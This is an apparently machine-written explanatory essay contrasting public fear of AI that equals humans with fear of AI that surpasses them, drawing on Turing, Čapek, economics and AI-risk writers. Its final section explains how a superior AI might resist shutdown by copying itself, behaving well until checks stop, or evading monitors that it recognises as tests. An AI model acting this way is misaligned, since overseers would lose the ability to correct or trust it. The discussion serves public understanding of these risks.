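# Fear of machines that equal us and fear of machines that surpass us: how public debate tells them apart

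## The two fears and what separates them

People often voice two fears at once in public debate about robots and artificial intelligence (AI). One is that machines will come to equal the human mind, reasoning, talking and creating about as well as a person and leaving little that only people can do. The other is that machines will surpass people, who will then lose their work, their safety or their say over events. The two fears can lead to different demands. People who fear an equal may object to machines that look or talk like people, even harmless ones, while those who fear a superior may care little about looks and want limits on what machines can do.

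### Level and breadth

People often contrast "surpassing human ability" with "matching human intellect". These phrases differ both in how well the machine performs (surpassing or matching) and in what is compared (a single ability, such as lifting or arithmetic, or everything a mind can do). Either can vary without the other, so there are four cases.

| | At one task | Across most or nearly all mental work |
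|---|---|---|
| The machine matches people | Software that spots abusive comments about as well as a skilled adult | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| The machine surpasses people | A crane, a calculator, a chess program | Superintelligence |

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind drew a finer version of this grid in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). Their columns separate narrow systems, which do one clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. Their rows grade a system against adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of those adults, an "expert" one reaches the 90th, an "exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. They rated detectors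 of abusive comments competent and the chess program Stockfish superhuman.

People fear some cells of the table much more than others. A crane lifts more than any human and a calculator outdoes every human at long division, yet almost nobody fears either. Morris and colleagues do not count calculator software as AI. A likely reason for the lack of fear is that people see cranes and calculators as tools. The review *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a classification of AI-related anxieties for use by psychiatrists, links unease about the boundary between human and machine to AI that seems to be more than a tool and to have judgment, emotions or consciousness.

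The passage of time may also partly explain the calm. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, quotes a radio talk in which the mathematical physicist Douglas Hartree still used "human computer" for a person who calculated with pencil and paper. Machines now do that work and are called computers. People who calculated for a living had more reason to mind a machine that surpassed them at that one task than anyone with a pocket calculator has now.

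Machines that match people at one task also mostly go unnoticed, though this depends on the task. Software that spots abusive comments as well as a moderator does will trouble few people outside the trade. A machine that passes for a person in conversation is likely to trouble many more. Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes a 2025 experiment at UC San Diego in which judges held typed conversations and decided whether they were talking to a human. They took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the real people, so by that measure the program surpassed people at seeming human.

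The usual contrast is therefore a poor guide to what frightens people, because it compares the top right-hand cell of the table with the bottom left-hand one, in effect AGI with a calculator. Anyone who finds "matching human intellect" the more frightening phrase may be reacting to the breadth of the machine's powers, without having a view on whether a machine that equals us is worse than one that surpasses us. A fair comparison would hold breadth fixed, for example by asking people about AGI and superintelligence, or about a chess program that plays like a club member and one that beats the world champion.

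### Robots, AGI and superintelligence

The word "robot" has a broader meaning in public speech than in engineering. People use it for factory arms, walking machines in films and, loosely, software that has no body. Researchers can use it almost as loosely. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) begin with *Star Wars* and *Terminator*, show volunteers footage of machines that clean, drive and look after the elderly, and discuss the answers alongside prominent people's warnings about AI. They note that most of the public had never dealt with a real robot and got their ideas from the news and films. An answer to a question about "robots" may therefore concern a body, a mind or a film character, and the respondent may not have decided which.

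Where a robot's looks matter, it helps to distinguish humanoids from androids. A humanoid has a human shape but is plainly a machine, while an android imitates a real person, down to the skin, hair and clothes. In the study by Yogeeswaran and colleagues, the humanoid was a robot named NAO, and the android was the Geminoid HI-2, a replica of the engineer who built it.

AGI and superintelligence refer to mental ability, and most definitions of them don't require a body. In its plain sense, AGI is AI that matches humans across most mental work, but a surprising number of definitions also include AI that surpasses them. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires an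 AI to "match or exceed" the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018 mentions only surpassing, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A later OpenAI statement, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans". News outlets pass this sense on to the public. For example, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes AGI as AI that surpasses humans in many respects.

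Other definitions require a machine only to equal humans. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this definition and disagrees with it. It argues that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way, so humans are a bad yardstick for generality, and that the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks would be a better one.

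AGI has so many meanings that a person who says they fear it could fear machines that equal us or machines that surpass us. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe an illusion of consensus, in which the word is so familiar that people assume they agree on what it means. The paper recommends that researchers name more specific goals than AGI.

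Burnell and colleagues propose a numerical test that removes some of the vagueness. It would measure an AI system on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculate what share of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of these people, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample.

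Whether a machine matches humans depends on which humans it is compared with. A system at the median already outperforms half of the people sampled, and one that equals the typical adult with a secondary education may fall well short of the skilled adults whom Morris and colleagues use as their standard. People of different ability could therefore see the same machine as their equal, superior or inferior.

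In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models already qualify as AGI by reasonable standards. They divide the evidence into tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the next is expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The models they considered had reached both. The highest tier is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which they do not require because few humans make them either. Johnson reports that Chen, a philosopher, complains that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence, and that people demand a perfection from AGI that no individual human has.

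Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all mental work, although since September 2026 the US government has also officially used the word for AI of any kind. Morris and colleagues define the older sense strictly, as a general system that outperforms every human.

### Threats to interests and threats to identity

Fears of machines also differ in what people are afraid of losing. Psychologists who study robots use a distinction from research on how human groups, such as nations or ethnic groups, see each other. A realistic threat is a perceived danger to people's jobs, resources or safety. "Realistic" refers to what is at stake, not to how likely the danger is. An identity threat is a perceived danger to what makes humans distinct or special. Research on human groups more often uses the term "symbolic threat", which also covers threats to a group's values and norms.

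Yogeeswaran and colleagues applied the distinction to robots by treating humanity as the group that feels threatened and robots as the outsiders. They measured each threat with five statements, which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For example, one statement about realistic threat was that the growing use of robots was costing humans their jobs, and one about identity threat was that advances in robotics were challenging the very essence of being human.

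This distinction may seem to match the earlier one, with a machine that equals us threatening our identity and a machine that surpasses us threatening our interests. Theory and research on human groups offer some support for this pairing. People like to see their own group as distinct from others and better, and studies have found that an outside group can be threatening because it is too similar. Other studies have found that people see highly competent groups as a danger to their material interests. If people respond to robots as they do to outside groups, the pairing seems to follow.

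Some research on attitudes to machines comes close to assuming that the fear of being surpassed is about safety and the fear of being equalled is about identity. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population*, an interview study, puts the fear of machines that attack people or do tasks better than people under threats to safety, and unease about machines that act independently, or look and behave like a person, under threats to identity. But the researchers chose these groupings themselves when they interpreted the interviews, so the study shows that the pairing comes naturally to careful readers, not that the fears themselves divide that way.

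There are good reasons not to separate the two fears by whether they concern income or pride. An employer can replace a worker with a machine that is only as good, if it costs less, so a machine that equals us can threaten a livelihood. A machine that surpasses us can hurt pride as well as income, and threat theory does not clearly separate the two. *Intergroup Threats* (Stephan and Stephan, 2016) defines realistic threats as threats of tangible harm to one's group, but it includes embarrassment and feeling inept in that harm, along with theft, economic loss and physical injury. By that definition, someone who feels stupid beside a clever machine faces a realistic threat.

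The two fears also overlap in the measurements. In the data of Yogeeswaran and colleagues, scores for the two threats had a correlation of 0.65, which means that each statistically accounts for about 42% of the variation in the other. People who worried about jobs and safety tended to worry about human uniqueness too. Hearing that robots could outperform humans raised both kinds of threat, not just realistic threat, and only among volunteers who had watched the android. Yogeeswaran and colleagues still treat the two threats as separate constructs, which a correlation of that size allows, but the results do not fit the simple pairing of each fear with one kind of threat.

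Research on human groups has the same difficulty. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) attributes mixed findings about whether realistic or symbolic threat matters more to the fact that the two rise and fall together in correlational studies, so their effects can't be separated. The 2025 study instead varied them independently in a simulated society of AI-driven agents. Realistic threat dominated, and symbolic threat drove hostility mainly when material danger was low. This is the right design, although simulated agents are weak evidence about people and these agents were not facing robots.

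### Turing on the radio, 1951

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, had tried something similar as a thought experiment. On 15 May 1951 he gave a talk called *Can Digital Computers Think?* on the BBC's Third Programme, a highbrow radio service. It was one of a series of five on the new calculating machines. Jones reports that the texts survive but no recording does, and that a typical broadcast on the service reached about 90,000 people in 1949. Another speaker in the series, Maurice Wilkes, remarked that one could count the working electronic computers on the fingers of one hand.

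Turing spent most of his talk arguing that a computer could behave like a brain. A digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine if it has enough storage and the right program. If the brain is a sort of machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated, a computer can imitate it too. Turing admitted that nobody yet knew how to write the program, but he thought someone probably would.

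He then turned to what he called the irrational arguments, meaning that many people do not like the idea. A machine that can think, he said, might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species ..." He compared the danger to the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us, which troubles nobody because pigs and rats have not grown much cleverer while we have lived with them. He thought the machines were a closer prospect and, if they came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

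In Turing's text, the machine thinks better than we do both when it humbles us and when it supersedes us, so the humbling does not correspond to the fear of an equal, as readers may assume. The two cases differ in whether humans control the power switch. Turing supposes, at least for the sake of argument, that human control of the switch removes the danger to safety, but the humiliation remains. A machine that surpasses us can therefore threaten our identity even when it does not threaten our safety.

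At about the same time, Turing gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* for The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. In it he dropped the reassurance about the switch. He expected that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. He also expected opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines.

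The fear of an equal appears elsewhere in the May broadcast. Turing noted that speakers customarily offer "a grain of comfort" by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, such as writing good English, being influenced by sex appeal or smoking a pipe. This does not address the fear that machines might take over, because a machine could do that without being able to smoke a pipe. It comforts only people who want something about themselves to stay beyond a machine's reach. Turing declined to offer it because he did not believe in any such limits. He did hope that nobody would put much effort into giving machines a human body, which he expected to be as unpleasant as artificial flowers.

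Jones could find only one review, by Martin Armstrong in *The Listener*, a BBC weekly. Armstrong also disliked the idea of a thinking machine but denied being frightened by it, objecting instead to the word "thinking". To say that a machine thinks, Armstrong wrote, is to define thought as a mechanical process.

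## The case for fearing machines that equal us

A machine that thought about as well as people do would have offended Armstrong just as much as a cleverer one. People who fear an equal have four main reasons: it could take our work, it would leave nothing special about having a human mind, it might have a right to decent treatment, and we might be unable to tell it from a person.

All four appear in *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play in which the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot". In the play, a factory makes robots as substitute workers. They have human form and are made from an artificial living substance rather than metal, without anything a worker can do without, such as the wish to play music. Customers buy them because a robot costs less than a cent an hour to run, including food. The robots eventually kill every human but one. One explanation in the play is that a scientist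 at the factory had made a few hundred of them more like people, at the heroine's request. The play partly mixes the two fears, since the robots also declare themselves stronger and more intelligent than humans.

### Replacement

An employer choosing between a person and a machine compares costs, so a machine can replace a worker without being better at the job. Agility Robotics makes a humanoid called Digit that carries bins in warehouses and factories. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting to Work*, Agility expected to charge less than $250,000 for each robot and aimed for at least 20,000 working hours from it, or five years of two shifts a day. That comes to at most $12.50 an hour, and a service contract would add a few dollars. Agility estimates that a large logistics company spends at least $30 for each hour an employee works, including benefits and overhead. If the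 robot costs $15.50 an hour in total and moves as many bins as the employee, it saves the company at least $14.50 an hour. The employee could then compete only by costing $15.50 an hour or less, so the robot's cost limits the employee's pay.

A machine can replace a worker even if it is slower. The company cares about the cost of a given amount of work, which is the robot's hourly cost divided by its speed relative to a person. At 60% of human speed, the $15.50 robot costs about $26 for an hour's worth of human work, still less than the employee's $30. At half speed it costs $31, so the company keeps the employee.

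Experience in real factories is less alarming so far. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* describes Digit robots at a car-parts plant in South Carolina, where they carry 25-pound baskets from a stamping press to a conveyor belt. The person who used to carry the baskets became a supervisor. Agility puts the robots' cost at $10 to $25 an hour, compared with $20 for an entry-level job at the plant. The robot there works only eight hours a day, so a $250,000 robot used every weekday for five years would work about 10,000 hours and cost $25 an hour. Wilkins reports in *Call The Sitter* that a contractor for Agility also watches the robot work. AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor* quotes a BMW manager who calls the humanoids on trial at another plant "still slower than humans". Only about 200 humanoids work in factories worldwide, by one consultant's count,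 so it is too early to judge their effect on jobs.

People who keep their jobs can also lose bargaining power when automation makes them easier to replace. Noema's *Uncanny Valets* notes that automation takes the skill out of trades and professions, which lets managers treat workers as interchangeable.

### The reply from comparative advantage

Economists have a standard reply that applies even to machines that are better than people at everything. Who should do a job depends on what else each candidate could be doing. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* gives an example. Suppose an AI using a certain amount of compute (processing power) produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute would produce $2,000 if the AI did electrical engineering instead. Using it for the appointment would lose $1,000, so the human doctor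 gets the work despite being five times less productive at it. The human has a comparative advantage in medicine, which means giving up less to do it. The argument requires that people and AI face different constraints, which Econlib identifies as time for people and compute for AI.

History seems to support the reply. Noahpinion points out that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite the automation in between.

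But the example assumes that there is too little compute for both the engineering and the appointments. If there is enough, an hour of the human doctor's time saves a fifth of the compute that an AI would need for the same work, and no clinic will pay more for the hour than that fifth costs. The doctor can earn up to $300 an hour if the full amount of compute costs $1,500, but only up to $10 if it costs $50.

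Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a general version of this result. In the model, AGI can do all valuable work, including physical work, and the supply of compute keeps growing. Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy, food and science as examples. Compute eventually moves into all bottleneck work, because any share left to people alone would stay fixed and hold back the rest of the economy. In the long run, a worker's wage is at most the value of the compute needed to do the same work.

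Some work may stay entirely human, perhaps in the arts or hospitality, because growth doesn't depend on it. Fortune (2026) told readers that this meant most jobs are not important enough to automate. This is limited comfort, because in Restrepo's model such work stays human only if it pays less than the compute needed to replace it.

Restrepo predicts that workers' share of national income will shrink towards zero, but that their total wages will end up at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. This argument works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and energy, it has to compete with the AGI economy for them.

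Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* examines how machines that can do any job could push wages below what a person needs to survive. It starts from a common formula for an economy's output, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. Machines that can do any job count as extra labour. If a is 0.6, and capital and technology stay the same, ten times as much labour cuts the wage to about 40% of what it was. In practice AGI would also improve technology and help to build capital, which Epoch AI thinks could keep wages up for many years. But innovation has physical limits, and land and energy remain scarce. The article's guess is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two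 in three chance within 100.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a unit of compute will be worth once compute is abundant. Noahpinion expects its value to keep rising, because a richer society will always find better uses for it. In Restrepo's model, the value settles at a constant level. Epoch AI expects it to fall eventually, as land and energy run short. Noahpinion accepts that its reply fails if the owners of AI outbid people for energy and land, as happened to horses when motor vehicles arrived, though it expects governments to prevent this. Comparative advantage ensures that people always have something useful to do, but it does not set a minimum on what they earn for it.

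Another reply is that firms compete as teams, and a team of people can beat an AI that outperforms each member. This reply works better against the fear of equal machines than against the fear of superior ones. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives an example in which coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, a kind of average that a low score pulls down. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 at both would beat each of these people individually but lose to the team. An AI that scored 10 at both would beat the team as well. Even the weaker AI might win on price, because a firm can run as many copies as it is willing to pay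 for.

### Distinctiveness

Restrepo ends by saying that workers would lose the sense that others need them, a loss that wages do not measure. The economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" in a world with AGI.

The argument from distinctiveness applies even if the machines take no one's job. Many animals are stronger or faster than people, but this bothers few people because they think of the mind as what makes them human. If a machine had an equal mind, people would no longer be distinctive in that way, even if the machine never harmed anyone.

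The historian Bruce Mazlish placed this loss in a series. According to Kirkus Reviews, his book *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993) describes three earlier shocks that each forced people to give up a claim to be unique. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and Freud uncovered the unconscious. The fourth discontinuity is the line people draw between themselves and their machines. According to Publishers Weekly, Mazlish held that people differ from machines only in degree and predicted that the line would soon disappear.

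None of the first three shocks involved a superior rival. Copernicus showed that the Earth was one of the planets, not that the others were better. If the fourth shock follows the same pattern, a machine needs only to be the same kind of thing as a human mind to cause it. The pattern is a weaker guide to whether people should be afraid. Mazlish expected humans and machines to grow together, and people to become something like a new species. Kirkus Reviews found the book ultimately unconvincing.

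Kang (2011), a historian who has written about automata, explains the unease differently. People make sense of the world by dividing it into opposites, such as day and night or inside and outside, and anything that breaks the division disturbs them, as a solar eclipse does. A thinking machine would share features with both people and things. On this account, its failure to fit either category disturbs people more than how clever it is.

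If the unease comes from how people divide up the world, it should vary with culture. *Who is Afraid of the Humanoid?* (Kaplan, 2004) argues that it does, comparing Western myths and novels about artificial beings with aspects of Japanese culture. On Kaplan's account, people in the West use machines to explain themselves, as when the pump became a model for the heart. Each new machine therefore changes what they think a human is and threatens to leave fewer traits that only humans have. Japan does not have as strong a taboo against artificial beings, and the distinction between natural and artificial matters less there, so in popular Japanese comics a good robot may well fight an evil human.

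Kaplan called the comparison a preliminary exploration, and surveys support it only in part. Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, in *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, found that British respondents felt more negative about humanoids than Japanese respondents did. But MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho found that university staff in the United States and Japan responded much alike. In tests of automatic associations, both groups linked pleasant things more with people than with robots, and weapons more with robots than with people. If Kaplan is even partly right, a machine that equals us need not feel like a loss, and the fear depends on what people base their identity on.

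### Moral standing

The heroine of *R.U.R.*, Helena Glory, comes to the factory on behalf of a League of Humanity that wants to free the robots. The managers find this funny and explain that freedom would be of no use to the robots because they don't want anything.

Her mission makes sense if people have claims on each other because they have minds. We think it wrong to own a person or to kill one for convenience, and the usual reasons are that people can suffer, make plans and care what happens to them. A machine with the same capacities would seem to have the same claims. A chess program has no such claims, however much better than us it plays, because it has none of these capacities.

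This is partly a fear that people might do wrong by creating millions of beings that deserve consideration and treating them as equipment. It is also a fear of the consequences of treating them properly. A robot that was owed wages and rest would no longer cost $15.50 an hour, and its owner could not simply switch it off or sell it. If robots were also owed a vote, their makers could create more voters by building more robots.

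The argument is weakest in its use of the word "equal". A machine can match people at most mental work without feeling anything, so its performance doesn't show whether it has feelings. Its statements don't show this either, because a programmer can make almost any machine say that it deserves rights. In a television interview, the humanoid robot Sophia answered a question about sexism by saying that robots should have rights equal to humans' or perhaps greater. The argument will not persuade people who think machines cannot have experiences, but it gives those who are unsure a reason to be uneasy before any machine demands anything.

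### Not knowing who is there

At the start of her visit to the factory, Helena mistakes a robot secretary for a woman and refuses to believe otherwise. She then mistakes the human managers for robots.

The second mistake matters because, if machines can pass for people, people have to prove that they are not machines. Many of the real people in the UC San Diego experiment failed to convince the judges. Isaac Asimov's science-fiction story "Evidence" is about this problem. A politician's rival accuses him of being a robot because nobody has seen him eat or sleep, and almost any proof would require him to give up his privacy. He finally hits a heckler, which Asimov's robots cannot do to a human, but the heckler may also have been a robot.

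In ordinary dealings, people rely on knowing that there is a person on the other side. A caller who begs for money may deserve help if she is real, and an apology means little if nobody is sorry. People therefore have a reason to object to a machine that passes as human, even when it does its job well. A machine that openly surpassed human abilities would be easier to spot, since no human multiplies ten-digit numbers in an instant.

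Asimov called the public's suspicion of robots in these stories the "Frankenstein complex", after the scientist in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel who is horrified by the being he has made. People in the stories fear that robots will replace or dominate them, although the robots' built-in laws forbid them to harm a human. People are most suspicious of the robots that look most human. If they feared only a machine's power, its looks should make little difference. Fiction cannot show that real people react this way, but psychologists have since tested the idea with real robots.

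### Whether people get used to it

The best objection to this fear is that people adjust. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess is still popular. Most players care about beating each other and do not mind that a phone could beat them. Once a computer masters a skill, many people also decide that the skill never needed much intelligence, which computer scientists call the AI effect. Copernicus and Darwin upset many people too, but most people are now comfortable with what they found. Familiarity may be enough to calm those who are still afraid of machines. Goethe-Institut's *Why are humans scared of robots?*, by a clinical psychologist, recommends gradual exposure, the standard treatment for a phobia.

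This is a strong objection to the argument from distinctiveness, but chess is a misleading example for jobs. Chess players want a human opponent and spectators want human drama, while a company that needs a contract translated has no such reason to keep paying a human translator. Getting used to machines also does not help people whose claims others ignore. It may make deception easier, since people who talk to machines all day have less reason to ask whether they are talking to a person or a machine.

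Those who fear an equal also argue that people could not adjust to it as they did to earlier machines, by turning to something the machines could not do. When computers took over calculation and then chess, people could say that real intelligence lay in language or judgment, and workers could move to new occupations. Noahpinion mentions digital media marketing and dance therapy, neither of which was a job in 1950. A machine that matches humans at all mental work leaves no such alternative. Epoch AI's definition of AGI includes the ability to do any new task that might arise, so creating new jobs would not help.

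The human touch is usually the last thing people name as safe from machines. Restrepo asks readers to imagine an AI that works as well as the best therapists in the world, is always available and never gets tired, and doubts that many would insist on a human instead. But an AI with those advantages surpasses human therapists rather than equalling them. If the machine were only as good as a human, plenty of patients might choose the human, and people could go on valuing friends and children for reasons unrelated to skill. Restrepo's reply therefore shows only that people could no longer base their worth, or their wages, on being the only ones who can do something, not that they would lose everything they care about.

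How quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks also matters. In Restrepo's model, if a shortage of compute limits automation, workers move gradually from one task to the next and their wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, machines take over each task as soon as someone works out how to automate it. A worker with one task left earns a premium for doing what no machine can. When a machine can do that task too, the wage drops at once to the cost of the compute needed to replace the worker.

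## The case for fearing machines that surpass us

Someone whose wage has fallen to the cost of compute can still vote for a government that taxes the owners of the compute. People who fear machines that surpass us worry about losing that kind of remedy too. If a machine outdid humans at nearly all mental work and did something they objected to, they might be unable to stop it. The usual argument for this has four steps:

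1. Humans control other species, and their own tools, by being cleverer.
2. A machine cleverer than humans across the board could foresee their attempts to correct it and defeat them.
3. If its aims differed from ours, we could not put this right afterwards.
4. A machine better than us at designing machines could widen the gap quickly.

An "aim" here is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably works towards. A chess program aims at checkmate in this sense, whether or not it feels or wants anything.

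### Cleverness and control

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on what people decide about forests and hunting. Intelligence explains only part of this, since one clever person alone in a forest controls very little. Humans also have language, hands, large numbers and thousands of years of written knowledge. The comparison therefore supports fear of smarter machines only if a machine could get these advantages or do without them. Software can learn from most of what people have written, and its owners can run many copies of it. It has no hands, but it could pay or persuade people to act for it.

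Rats, mosquitoes and bacteria thrive among us despite centuries of effort to get rid of them, so a less clever species can escape our control. People might hold out against machines too, but that is little comfort, since rats have no say in how people run cities. Tools support the argument less well than animals do, because a hammer does nothing by itself and would stay under control even if its owner were stupid.

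### Defeating correction

Turing's remedy in 1951 was to turn off the power at strategic moments. But a machine achieves nothing while it is off, so staying on helps with almost any aim. A clever enough machine would therefore have a reason to stop people from turning it off, even if it had no survival instinct. It might copy itself to other computers, become too useful to turn off, or behave well until people stopped checking. We may be unable to predict which method it would use, just as a club player can't predict a chess champion's moves but can predict that the champion will win.

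Chess also shows how this step can fail. The strongest program loses to a competent player if it starts without most of its pieces, and machines would start at a similar disadvantage because people control the power stations, chip factories and armies. Intelligence helps less when the outcome depends on chance or on facts that nobody can discover by thinking.

People could also use other machines to watch for trouble. This works only if the watchers are reliable and the watched machine behaves the same way when it is not being tested. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon, who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks models now routinely recognise tests.

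### Aims that differ from ours

Engineers adjust a modern AI system many times until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims into it directly. They then infer its aims from its behaviour. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed" in an essay quoted in The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*. He argues that because machine intelligence comes from such a different process, nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default. Researchers call the task of making it follow them "alignment".

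One could reply that models learn from human writing and feedback, and might pick up human aims well enough. People also put up with each other's differing aims all the time. The argument holds only if a machine's aims would differ from human aims enough to matter once it had great power.

The case for fear also depends on people getting no useful practice with weaker machines first. Weaker machines make mistakes that engineers can study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argues that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. Pessimists answer that a method that works on a machine people can switch off may fail on one they can't, and that nobody can safely test this. Much of the disagreement is about how well lessons from weak machines apply to strong ones.

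Even machines that obeyed perfectly would not be safe for everyone. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reports that Pachocki also warned of an extreme concentration of power if a few people with powerful computers could do work that once took thousands of experts. Most people would then lose their say over events to the machines' owners.

### Machines that design machines

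A machine that improves itself could leave people too little time to learn from their mistakes. Suppose it improves its own ability by 10%, and each gain lets it find a further gain r times as large. The gains are 10, 10r, 10r² and so on. If r is less than 1, they add up to 10/(1 − r) per cent, which is 20% when r is 0.5 and 100% when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The argument depends on r staying high for a long time, but the easiest improvements usually come first.

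The speed of improvement also depends on how much of the development work is thinking. Imagine that a new version takes twelve months to develop and that each version thinks twice as fast as the one before. If development is all thinking, the next version takes six months, the one after that takes three, and every later version arrives within two years of the start. But if six of the twelve months are spent building chips and running experiments that faster thinking cannot speed up, no version takes less than six months.

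Amodei thinks the process has begun. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This is evidence of acceleration, but it does not show whether it will continue without limit. The fear also does not depend entirely on speed, because machines could overtake people over several decades and still be impossible to correct if everyone had come to depend on them by then.

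### From Butler to Bostrom

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, made the comparison with animals in 1863. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, he argued that machines were evolving much faster than living things, with people doing the selecting. Eventually, we would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. Butler expected the machines to treat us kindly rather than revolt, because they would need us to look after them. He thought the people who spent their days tending machinery were already becoming servants. He urged his readers to destroy every machine, and added that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how serious he was.

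Butler's machines still needed people to improve them. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, removed that limit in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good favoured building it, and opened the article by claiming that human survival depended on doing so early.

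Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, doubted that machines more intelligent than humans would be docile. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, he asked his audience to imagine a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have plenty of time to devise helpful advice that would also set him free. Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the point beyond which humans can no longer foresee events. He expected the technology for superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and thought competition would stop anyone from holding back.

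In *March of the Machines* (1997), the British cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick considered a machine takeover all but inevitable. He explained that machines might come to resist people without anyone designing them to, because some machines that can modify themselves may move toward a will to survive, and people will find those the hardest to turn off. Meanwhile, businesses keep paying for more automation, and arms races push armies to give their weapons more autonomy.

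Reviewers were not convinced. John Durant replied in the *New Statesman* that computers express human power because we use them, not the other way round. That was true of the computers of 1997, but it may not be true of much more capable ones. Durant also objected to Warwick's claim that Deep Blue had deliberately let Kasparov win their 1996 match. Two Russian reviewers, Medvedev and Aldasheva, argued that people could fight rebellious machines with other machines.

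Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear into the technology industry in 2000, when *Wired* published his article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robotics. He argued that only large governments could build nuclear weapons, while the new technologies might let small groups cause mass destruction. He proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research. The legal scholar John McGinnis later objected that bans on AI research would fail, because the research is easy to hide and has many harmless uses. McGinnis preferred to speed up work on friendly AI.

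The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the fullest version of this case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine's cleverness and its aims can vary independently, so it would not become kind just by becoming clever. He also pointed out that a machine whose aims differ from its makers' would do best to cooperate while it is weak. This makes good behaviour in tests poor evidence of what a stronger machine would do. It also makes the argument hard to refute, because people would see well-behaved machines whether or not the danger was real.

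### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Famous people then took the argument to a much larger audience. In October 2014 Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla, compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Two months later the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans could not compete because biological evolution is slow.

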